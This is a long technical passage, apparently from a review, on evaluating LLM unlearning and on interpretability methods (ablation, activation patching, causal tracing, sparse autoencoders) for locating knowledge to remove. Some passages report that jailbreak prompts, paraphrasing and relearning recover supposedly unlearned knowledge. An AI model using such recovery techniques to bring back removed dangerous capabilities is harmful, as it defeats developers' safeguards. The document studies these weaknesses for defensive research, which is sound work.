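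Extraction strength measures how much of an answer a researcher must supply before the network completes the rest exactly. If the network needs the first k of n tokens, the score is roughly 1 − k/n, so a network that completes a 20-token answer from the first 5 tokens scores 0.75. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared extraction strength with four other measures by attacking unlearned models in several ways and checking whether scores before and after the attack still correlated. Extraction strength did best overall. But it requires an exact match, so a network that retains the fact and gets only the nineteenth of 20 tokens wrong scores 0.05.

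Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested how well different measures detect knowledge. They trained 30 small models on the forget-set information in various forms and 30 on similar text without it, then checked whether each measure scored the first group higher. Given one model from each group, ROUGE, a common measure of overlap in wording, ranked the two correctly 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. A model can score well on ROUGE by reproducing the phrasing of an answer while getting the fact wrong. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar check on a model that handles images as well as text. As in *OpenUnlearning*, some of the measures that best detected knowledge were less reliable after the model was further trained or compressed.

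### Comparing methods at the same amount of forgetting

Most unlearning methods damage the network more the longer they run, so a method can seem to do little damage because its developer stopped it early. In the invented example below, a network starts at 70% on both the forget questions and a test of retained abilities, and two methods lower the forget score.

| Forget score | Retained score, method A | Retained score, method B |
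|---|---|---|
| 70% (before) | 70% | 70% |
| 45% | 68% | 67% |
| 30% | 58% | 64% |

Suppose a paper stops A at 45% and B at 30%. A has kept 68% and B 64%, so A seems to cause less collateral loss. But when A also runs down to 30%, it keeps 58%, six points less than B. If 45% were enough forgetting for the developer's purpose, A would be the better choice by one point. Comparing the methods at the same level can therefore still mislead, unless it is the level the developer needs.

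Wang and colleagues match retention instead and compare forgetting. They mix the weights from before and after unlearning,

θ_mixed = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

and pick the largest α that keeps retention close to its original level. Before mixing, gradient ascent forgets more and NPO retains more, so neither is clearly ahead. After mixing, in a test on Llama-2-7B with 5% of TOFU to forget, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.70 for gradient ascent and 0.11 for NPO, against 0.77 before any unlearning. Almost all of gradient ascent's apparent forgetting had come from damaging the network generally. The ranking is not fixed, though. With 1% to forget, gradient ascent did better, at 0.13 against 0.25.

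Lee and colleagues use two measures to make the same kind of comparison in their experiments on localised unlearning. MU95 is the forget quality when model utility has fallen to 95% of its starting value. AUES is the area under a curve that plots retention against forgetting, both based on extraction strength, as unlearning proceeds. AUES avoids the need to choose a stopping point, but it also counts stages that no developer would accept, and it can hide a crossing like the one in the table. *CALIBURN* (2026) takes a looser approach and sets thresholds. It counts a method as successful if it achieves over 80% of RMU's forgetting and loses no more than 15% of utility, but two methods that pass can still differ widely.

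### Predicting the damage in advance

All these measures can be taken only after unlearning. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) ask whether a developer could predict the damage from the texts alone. They divide the effect of unlearning into three layers. L1 is the loss on the forget set, which is intended. L2 is the loss on other passages from the same subject area, and L3 is the loss on passages from different areas.

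They grouped Wikipedia passages by meaning into ten areas and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each area, 100 sets in all. They then unlearned each set separately in two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a network to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions. They kept the settings fixed, so for a given model and method only the forget set changed. To measure loss, they divided the network's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts a text, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

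In all six combinations of model and method, the average ratio was highest for L1 and lowest for L3. With gradient ascent on Llama, it was 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 in the same area and 2.42 in the others. Damage therefore decreases with distance from the target but still affects unrelated subjects. Some of this damage probably comes from the general breakdown that gradient ascent can cause. NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage but also caused far less forgetting, with ratios between 1.05 and 1.65 on the forget set. These results compare layers within each method and do not rank the methods at equal forgetting.

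Perplexity can rise without the network losing facts, so Su and colleagues also tested it with multiple-choice questions about the passages, though only for gradient ascent on Llama. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set (from 61.4% to 52.1%), 3.6 points in the same area and 2.9 points elsewhere. The order is the same as for perplexity, but the network lost rather little knowledge even though its perplexity had risen fivefold. The loss in unrelated areas was almost as large as the loss in the same area.

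For the prediction, they defined a damage ratio that adjusts for the amount of forgetting:

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the test passages) ÷ log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A ρ of 0 means no damage on the test passages, and 1 means as much damage as on the forget set. For gradient ascent on Llama, ρ averages about 0.8 in the same area and 0.5 in the others. Su and colleagues trained three standard statistical models to predict ρ from 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length, variety of words and closeness in meaning. The strongest single feature was the distance in meaning between the forget set and the test passages, with more damage on closer passages. The models used no results from unlearned networks as inputs.

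The main test used a subject area that had not been used to fit the predictor. The best of the three statistical models explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ, depending on the network and the method, and ρ was easiest to predict for UNDIAL. These figures overstate how well the predictor would work in practice, because a developer would have to choose the statistical model in advance. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the model that did best in cross-validation explained 87% of the variation in that test but only 50% in the new subject area.

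Su and colleagues mainly recommend the predictor for ranking, so that developers know which combinations to check first. The evidence for this use is less consistent. They report rank correlations of up to 0.93 between predicted and actual damage when they held out one area at a time. But a separate comparison on Llama, described as using the same procedure, gives 0.54 to 0.59 for the full predictor. Distance in meaning alone gives 0.35 to 0.60, and for UNDIAL the other features add nothing. The study also leaves out RMU and other methods that work on activations. The predictor is still a useful baseline for network maps. It compares texts without locating anything in the network, so a map meant to predict collateral loss should do better.

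### Knowledge that survives unlearning

A network can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. The easiest check is to rephrase the question or the answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a small model called Phi-1.5, gradient ascent reduced extraction strength from 0.56 to 0.30 on the original wording, but only from 0.237 to 0.235 on paraphrased versions. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. Many standard scores don't include this check. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) notes that its own four scores come from straightforward queries, which do not show whether a more determined questioner could recover the information.

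Another approach is to look at the weights. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024; published in 2025 as *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*) introduced ConceptVectors, a benchmark that relies on the value vectors in a network's MLPs. Multiplying a value vector by the network's output table gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the top tokens sometimes share an obvious subject. For one vector in LLaMA 2, they include "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "Ministry".

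Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 and then their own judgement to pick out vectors with a clear subject. They added random noise to each vector and kept it only if the network's answers about that subject changed substantially while its answers about other subjects stayed similar. This left 285 vectors in two models, which they examined again after applying standard unlearning methods. In LLaMA 2, gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods made the network much worse at answering questions about the subject but left its vector's top tokens almost unchanged (a similarity of at least 0.98, where 1 means identical).

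The remaining knowledge was also usable. Hong and colleagues tried jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions) on a network that had unlearned ten concepts, one at a time, by gradient difference. One prompt raised the average activation of the concept vectors from 2.14 to 3.07, above the original network's 2.50 on ordinary questions.

Directly damaging the vector changed almost all of its top tokens. The effect on other knowledge is less clear. In LLaMA 2, answers about the target concept had a ROUGE overlap of 0.59 with the originals, compared with 0.68 for answers about other concepts. In the second model, OLMo, the overlaps were 0.73 and 0.69. By this measure the unrelated answers changed slightly more in OLMo, but another measure of wording gives the opposite order. Hong and colleagues also chose concepts that have a clear vector, and many concepts may not have one.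 An intact vector is good evidence that some knowledge remains, but the knowledge could still be stored elsewhere after the vector is destroyed.

A third test checks for relearning, the return of removed knowledge after further training. Retraining a network on the facts it lost proves little, since any network can learn them. Deeb and Roger therefore retrain the network on some of the removed facts and test whether it recovers others that can't be guessed from those. If it does, the network must still have held the recovered facts. Dorna and colleagues instead compare how quickly the unlearned network relearns the material with how quickly a network that was never trained on it does.

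### What a map adds when the cut can be undone

The case for mapping is weaker for neural networks than for surgery, because a developer can test a cut on a copy of the network first and a surgeon has no copy of the patient. The developer could skip the map, try many cuts and keep the best one.

A map could reduce the computation needed to search for neurons to remove. The MLP neurons of LLaMA3.1-8B form about 100 billion pairs, far too many to try. But ordinary unlearning adjusts all the weights together instead of trying neurons one by one. This usually takes modest computation, and mixing the old and new weights then allows many strengths of removal from a single run. To show that mapping saves computation, researchers would have to give mapped and unmapped methods the same total computing budget, including the computation used to make the map, and compare the results at equal levels of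 forgetting.

The stronger argument for mapping concerns abilities that nobody tests. A rehearsal reveals only the damage that its tests cover. Repeated rehearsals make this worse, because a developer who tries a thousand cuts and keeps the one with the best scores will tend to pick a cut whose damage falls outside the tests. A good map could limit that damage too, by keeping the change away from components that other abilities use. Evidence for this would have to come from abilities that played no part in making the map, training the network or choosing the cut. It would also need a random-region control, which applies the same removal method to an equally large set of components chosen at random, because any benefit might otherwise come simply from changing fewer weights. Researchers could also search both networks for failures with equal effort, as Ko and colleagues did after ordinary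 unlearning.

A map might also make removal last longer by directing the change at the stored knowledge instead of the pathway used to retrieve it. Hong and colleagues report encouraging results in LLaMA 2, where they could damage a concept's vector enough that jailbreaks recovered almost nothing about that concept, while answers about other concepts stayed fairly close to the originals. But a jailbreak is a weaker attack than further training, and they tested concepts with a known vector. The relevant test would compare relearning after a mapped cut and after a random-region cut that initially caused just as much forgetting. Developers can also run this test on a copy before they publish the weights. If the cut fails after publication, they cannot fix the copies other people already have.

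## Ways to find where a network does something

Most techniques for mapping a network work like stimulation mapping. Researchers change one component's activation during a run and measure how the output changes. The techniques differ in what replaces the normal activation, so a component can look important under one technique and irrelevant under another.

Many of the experiments use a task called indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Tom left the office, Anna handed the keys to", the network should continue with "Tom". Researchers usually score the answer in logits, the raw numbers a network gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The score is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, so zero means the network gives both names the same probability.

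### Steering

Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. It is the closest match to making a limb move with current, because the researcher tries to produce the behaviour. To find a vector for politeness, for example, researchers can run the network on polite and rude prompts and subtract the average activations h at one layer:

v = (average h on polite prompts) − (average h on rude prompts)

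h′ = h + αv

α sets how strongly the network is steered. If the network becomes more polite as α rises, the direction can control politeness. Steering along a single direction takes little compute, since it needs only the runs that supply the averages and a few more at each strength. But someone has to propose the direction first, so steering is better for testing a guess than for searching a whole network.

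A direction can steer the output even if the network does not normally use it, because the added vector may act through an otherwise inactive route. A direction can also carry information about a computation without steering the output. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gave the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct problems of the form (a ± b) × c. A direction in its activations clearly distinguished addition from subtraction, but adding it did not make the model give the other operation's answer.

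### Ablation

Ablation means switching a component off, as current does when it arrests speech. The component's importance is the network's loss (its error on the task) with the component off, minus its loss when intact. There are several ways to switch a component off:

| Method | What replaces the component's activation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs |
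| Resample ablation | Its activation on another input, chosen at random |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that keeps the network's loss lowest |

The choice of replacement value matters because setting a neuron to zero can do damage of its own. If a neuron's activation is usually near 5, later layers are adapted to values near 5, and a sudden zero may disrupt them. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the component carried. They introduced optimal ablation to minimize spoofing. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small (2019), the typical component's importance under optimal ablation was 11% of its importance under zero ablation and 33% of its importance under mean ablation. Most of the damage from the two older methods therefore came from the replacement value.

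Zero ablation can even reverse a behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a test in which researchers kept only the neurons they had identified as important and set the rest to zero. The score fell from 1.69 to −0.57, so the network now favoured the wrong answer, which a scale that stopped at zero would have hidden.

Mean or optimal ablation is better for finding out what a component contributes. But if a developer plans to remove the component by setting its output to zero, zero ablation is the right test, because the actual removal will cause the same spoofing.

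Zero, mean and resample ablation need one run per component for each prompt. Testing every MLP neuron in LLaMA3.1-8B separately would take nearly 459,000 runs per prompt. Optimal ablation takes more compute, because researchers have to search for the best constant for each component.

Programming mistakes can also make the map wrong. A layer mixes the outputs of its attention heads before passing them on. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, which removed a little of every head's output instead of all of one head's output.

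To check whether other tasks needed the same heads, Quirke scored each head by how much ablating it damaged the target task, minus the worst damage to any other task tested. The search covered three models and six kinds of task, including arithmetic, dates and factual recall. In 13 of the 18 pairings of model and task, it found a group of five heads that was clearly selective for the target task. This score gives a better indication of what else removal would damage than measuring the target task alone, although the heads may also serve abilities outside the six. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other components may compensate for its absence.

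### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another and measures the change in output. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend it over ablation in most situations because the researcher can choose what differs between the inputs. For example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that track the landmark, while patching between English and Italian versions of the first prompt finds those that track the language.

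The researcher runs the network on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second prompt, replacing one component's activation with that component's saved activation from the first. This is repeated for every component, so it takes about as much compute as ablation.

Patching can go in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain it.

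### Necessity and sufficiency in a worked example

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the corrupted prompt is "The warehouse is in the city of". The score is the logit for Rome minus the logit for Paris. Only two components, A and B, affect the score, and neither feeds into the other. The table gives invented scores for two possible networks.

| Activation of A | Activation of B | Network 1 | Network 2 |
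|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 6 | 6 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 5 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 5 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 |

Denoising A means starting from the bottom row and making A clean, which gives the second row. In network 1 this raises the score from 0 to 5, so A is nearly sufficient. Noising A means starting from the top row and corrupting A, which gives the third row. In network 1 this lowers the score only from 6 to 5, so A is hardly necessary. The same holds for B, because either component alone is almost enough to produce the answer.

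In network 2, denoising A raises the score only from 0 to 1, while noising it lowers the score from 6 to 1. Each component is necessary but not sufficient. A developer could cut either one to make this network stop answering "Rome". In network 1, the developer would have to cut both, and a search that noised one component at a time would have missed them.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often patch some components, see the behaviour change and call those components "the" mechanism, although other components may be just as sufficient. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that even "sufficient" components may not be able to do the task alone, because the rest of the network is still running when they are patched.

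### What patching leaves out

Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. A component that does the same thing on both is invisible, even if the task depends on it. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, puts this in a formula. Suppose a component adds βα(x) to the score on input x, where β is fixed and α depends on the input, and the other contributions stay the same. Then

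change from patching = β × [α(source) − α(destination)]

change from ablation = −β × α(destination)

If a component adds 5 to the score on both the source and destination prompts, patching it from one to the other changes nothing, while ablating it lowers the score by 5. If it adds 9 on the source and 1 on the destination, patching raises the destination score by 8, while ablation lowers it by 1. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other. Deleting a component removes its whole contribution, so ablation predicts the immediate effect better than patching does.

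A successful patch can also mislead about what a component does. Quirke found that Qwen needed a group of heads to add and subtract times of day. After switching them off, Quirke restored the leading head's activations at the prompt and repaired 82% of the damage. This suggested that the heads select between addition and subtraction. But when Quirke moved their activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21. The corresponding rise was 1.34 in a control where both prompts required the same operation. The patch had transferred the prompt's general context, not the choice of operation.

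The map also depends on how researchers measure the output. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise an answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer logit differences, but a patch that only damages the network can make the wrong answer less likely and so appear to have restored the right one.

### Effects further downstream

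Changing one component changes the input to every later component that reads from it, so a large effect on the output may depend on computation several layers later. Path patching passes the changed activation to only one later component, while the others receive the original. This can show whether component A affects the output directly or only through component B. Testing pairs of components takes many more runs than testing components one at a time, so researchers normally use path patching after a broader search.

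### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing together with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by editing the weights of one MLP. Causal tracing is a form of denoising in which random noise takes the place of a second prompt. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".
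2. In the corrupted run, researchers add noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes less likely. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the normal values.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activation at one layer and one token.

If P is the probability of the right answer,

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

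In GPT-2 XL, the average total effect over 1,000 facts was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's contributions recovered only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the facts.

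The third run repeats for every layer and token, so a ten-token prompt in this 48-layer model takes 480 runs. The peak may show where information has collected rather than where the network stores it, because a layer's activation includes everything earlier layers have added. Meng and colleagues addressed this by freezing the later MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers still did, which supports their view that the middle MLPs are necessary. The result also depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise, the network can still recover the right answer.

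Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, classify causal tracing as output tracing because it measures only a component's effect on the final answer. They suspected that such methods tend to identify components that extract and format an answer rather than those that look it up. To find the lookup stage for facts about athletes, they trained a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the activations, and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose quickly. A probe shows where information becomes readable, but not whether the network uses it there.

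### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the result of patching every component without doing the patches. If M is the output score, a the component's current activation and a′ the one that would replace it,

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

The gradient ∇M(a) measures how quickly the score changes with the activation. Researchers run the network once on each prompt, then make one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find gradients. These passes give an estimate for every component at once.

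Attribution patching estimates an effect by assuming that the score keeps changing at its initial rate. If the score hardly responds to a small change in the activation but jumps after a larger one, the estimate is near zero even though the real effect is large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one head that helps to detect repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a developer who used the estimates to cut the top 20 would have missed it.

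They traced most of the error to the layers after the component rather than the component itself. Their correction adds a term for how the gradient changes as the activation changes, which requires one more backward pass for each corrected component. It reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the remaining one, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the change in activation was too large for a single step, and splitting the step into five brought the error down to 18%. They also use the size of the correction to flag components whose estimates may be unreliable, which researchers can then patch exactly.

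The approximation can fail badly in other kinds of network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared exact and estimated effects in models that control robots. In one model, π0.5, the correlation was only 0.10, even after the researchers left out one type of altered instruction.

### Scoring neurons and weights

The same approximation can score a single neuron or weight. Setting it to zero changes it by minus its current value, so for a neuron with activation m or a weight w,

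estimated change = −m × ∂M/∂m, or −w × ∂M/∂w

One backward pass scores all the weights in a model, even if there are billions. But each score estimates the effect of removing one weight while all the others stay in place. Removing thousands together adds interactions between them, and measuring these for every pair would take far too much computation. The highest-scoring weights are therefore not necessarily the best group to remove.

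Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, reduce their dependence on gradients by patching first. They pair dangerous questions with harmless ones on the same topic and patch in both directions, starting with whole layers and moving down to smaller modules. Then they score individual weights only in the modules they have selected. A module's score is

C = (fall in the dangerous score after noising) + β × (rise in the harmless score after denoising)

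where β sets the importance of the second term. In three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, the top 20% of modules accounted for between 47% and 58% of the total effect. The capability was therefore concentrated, but nearly half or more of the effect lay elsewhere.

Adding the two terms hides the difference between necessity and sufficiency. With β = 1, component A in the worked example scores 1 + 5 = 6 in network 1 and 5 + 1 = 6 in network 2, although cutting it alone would stop the answer only in network 2. Reporting the two terms separately avoids this problem.

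### Sparse autoencoder features

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks represent more features than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The directions d and the offset b are fixed after training, while the strengths f depend on the input and are mostly zero. Each direction is called a feature. Researchers can ablate a feature by setting its strength to zero, steer with it by increasing its strength, or patch in its strength from another input.

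Someone has to train an autoencoder for each part of the network they want to map, unless a published one exists. The autoencoder also only approximates the network's activations, so anything its dictionary leaves out is missing from the map.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether smaller units give better maps. For six tasks, they identified circuits, groups of components that together support a task. They first mapped attention heads and whole MLPs, using a refined form of attribution patching. Typically, 89% of the components in one example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits. But removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With single neurons, that gap grew to 29.4 points, while the typical overlap between examples fell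 to 4%. Features in Gemma-2-2B were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

Mapping smaller units could help a developer avoid damaging a network's performance on other tasks when removing a capability, but a map made from one set of examples may miss units that matter for another set.

### Activations outside their normal range

All these interventions can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from the origin, although both of its coordinates came from normal activations.

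They found such shifts in three common kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. They also note that some experiments multiply feature strengths by up to 15. A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a pathway the network does not normally use. The output may then seem to confirm the researcher's guess about how the network works.

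One precaution against mistaking general disruption for a specific effect is to repeat the disturbance where it should do nothing. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this in the model Gemma 3. Steering, patching and noise shifted the activations by similar amounts at two neighbouring tokens but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the results. Another precaution is to steer along the curved surface where normal activations lie instead of in a straight line, as in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026).

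### How far the maps agree

Li and Subramani also compared two fast methods on the same examples. Both multiply the difference in a component's activation by a measure of its influence on the output, but they calculate that influence differently. The two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The choice of method affected the map more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

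Ablation and patching do not always point to the same layers, even for heads in the same model. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. For two of its heads, both techniques had their largest effects in layers 12 and 13. For a third, ablation had its largest effect at layer 0 and patching at layer 6.

Even within one family of techniques, the result depends on the settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) mapped indirect object identification in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. About 48% of those circuits were mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones. A typical pair shared only 4% of its connections. Differences in size explain some of this, since a circuit of 10 connections can share at most 1% with one of 1,000.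 When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed in whether the early, middle or late layers dominated, compared with 38% for random circuits. The maps therefore contained some information, but less than a single diagram would suggest. The study covered one task in one small, old model, and newer models may give different results.

Agreement is better in some cases. *Weight Patching* (2026) applies patching to a network's parameters instead of its activations. On one task in Llama-3.1-8B, it found the same heads and neurons whether the researchers measured changes in the final output or in an internal vector. That comparison varied only the measure of success, though, not the mapping technique.

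Two maps can also differ and both be correct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an exhaustive search of small networks trained on logical functions, which found several circuits in the same network that each reproduced its behaviour without error. A developer who cuts only one of these circuits may leave another that can still do the task.

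## Whether the map shows where to cut

A map of a network can correctly show which components hold a piece of knowledge and still be a poor guide to removal, because changing other components might remove that knowledge with less collateral loss. A surgeon removes a function by cutting the tissue that supports it, but a developer who uses further training for unlearning can also suppress an answer by altering weights that previously had nothing to do with it.

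### Two early warnings

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, rewrites facts in the layers where causal tracing had its largest effects on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly, and traced each one. Then they used ROME at nine different layers to make the model give a false answer, for instance that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit as

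rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) ÷ (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

A stronger tracing effect at a layer did not generally go with a higher score for edits there, as it would if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

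ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The result was similar for a neighbourhood score, which falls if an edit about Paris changes the model's answers about Marseille, so tracing did not help to protect nearby facts either.

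Their explanation is that a fact could be stored in many layers and happens to be stored in some of them, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think tracing shows where information travels as the model runs. Guo and colleagues suspect that tracing finds the components that extract an answer but misses those that look it up, which would also fit the result.

Later the same year, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested whether localisation methods can find where a model stores a text. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given text, so they put new text in a known place. They picked 1% of the value vectors in a model's MLPs at random and trained only those vectors on a sentence about something that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, until the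 model had memorised it. They then tested how well each localisation method could find those vectors. The table gives the share that each method found in Pythia-6.9B, depending on how many vectors it could pick.

| Method | Picking 1% of vectors | Picking 5% of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Activations | 7.9% | 27.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 27.2% |
| Slimming | 39.9% | 66.5% |
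| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | 76.4% |

The Activations method ranks neurons by how strongly they respond and how long their value vectors are. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the activations rise from zero to their normal values. Slimming and Hard Concrete, which come from research on making networks smaller, train a mask over many neurons together. In Pythia-2.8B, Chang and colleagues also tried switching neurons off one at a time. Selecting 5% of neurons this way found only 21.4% of the true vectors, compared with 72.1% for Hard Concrete, perhaps because other neurons compensated when one was switched off.

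In a second test, they looked for passages the models had memorised during their original training. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked how much of the next 48 it could reproduce. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia-6.9B made the model lose 57.7% of the target tokens on average. However, every localisation method had trouble erasing the target without also damaging other memorised passages, because those passages depended on some of the same neurons.

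Chang and colleagues chose to switch neurons off because this leaves little freedom to change the model's behaviour in other ways, so it can work only if the map is right. Training selected weights may succeed even when the map is wrong. Most unlearning methods train weights, so a map that works well for switching neurons off may not help them much.

### Three maps against random choice

Lee and colleagues tested this for unlearning by comparing three localisation methods with a random-region control. Earlier work had examined one method at a time: Hase and colleagues studied causal tracing, and *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) looked at a method for steering models towards truthful answers. Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on all of TOFU's questions about fictitious authors, then used negative preference optimisation (NPO) to make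 them forget 10% of the questions, changing only 10% of the value vectors.

The three methods were Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE. MemFlex compares each vector's gradient on the forget set with its gradient on the retain set. It picks vectors where the forget gradient is large and the two gradients point in sufficiently different directions. WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for interfering with retention. MemFlex and WAGLE therefore take some account of what should stay.

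Higher is better in every column of the table below. AUES covers the whole course of unlearning, while MU95 gives forget quality at the point where model utility has fallen by 5%. Forget quality is a p-value, which can't be negative, so the negative MU95 figures must be logarithms.

| Vectors trained | LLaMA3.1: AUES | LLaMA3.1: MU95 | OLMo2: AUES | OLMo2: MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
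| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random vectors did best in all four columns. On LLaMA, their lead over WAGLE in AUES is smaller than the standard deviation across random selections (0.005). Their lead over WAGLE is clearer in the other columns.

Lee and colleagues varied the set-up for WAGLE on LLaMA in three tests. The first trained 5% of the vectors, the second replaced NPO with RMU, and the third returned to WAGLE's original procedure, which ranks individual weights. WAGLE's AUES was 0.005 above random choice in the first two tests and 0.004 below it in the third, and its MU95 was worse than random choice in all three. The third test provides the least evidence about localisation because the original procedure trains 80% of the weights.

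These results could mean that the maps were bad. Activations was among the weaker methods in Chang and colleagues' test, and Lee and colleagues did not include the two best, Hard Concrete and Slimming.

### A perfect map made little difference

To rule out bad maps, Lee and colleagues created an oracle region, meaning components known to hold the knowledge because the experimenters put it there. The procedure has four steps:

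1. Train the whole model on the retain set. The result also serves as the reference model.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the forget set. They are the oracle region.
3. Pick another 10% from the remaining vectors as the random region.
4. Unlearn the forget set twice from the same starting model, once changing only the oracle region and once changing only the random region.

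They did this with NPO, RMU, a weighted form of gradient ascent, and DPO, which here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. Testing each method on two models with two measures gave 16 comparisons, each averaged over five random selections. The oracle region had the better average in nine and the random region in seven. No difference came close to statistical significance (every p-value was above 0.3), and the average AUES of the two regions never differed by more than 0.007. In a further test on invented personal records, such as phone numbers and email addresses, the AUES was 0.482 for the oracle region and 0.473 for the random one (p = 0.44).

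Five selections could miss a small advantage, but they would probably have revealed a large and general one. A more serious limit is that none of the methods made the model forget very well. The best average MU95 was −8.56, for NPO in LLaMA's oracle region. Even if that is a natural logarithm, the p-value is only about 0.0002, so the test could easily distinguish the unlearned model from the reference. Knowing the location might matter more for a method that came closer to real removal.

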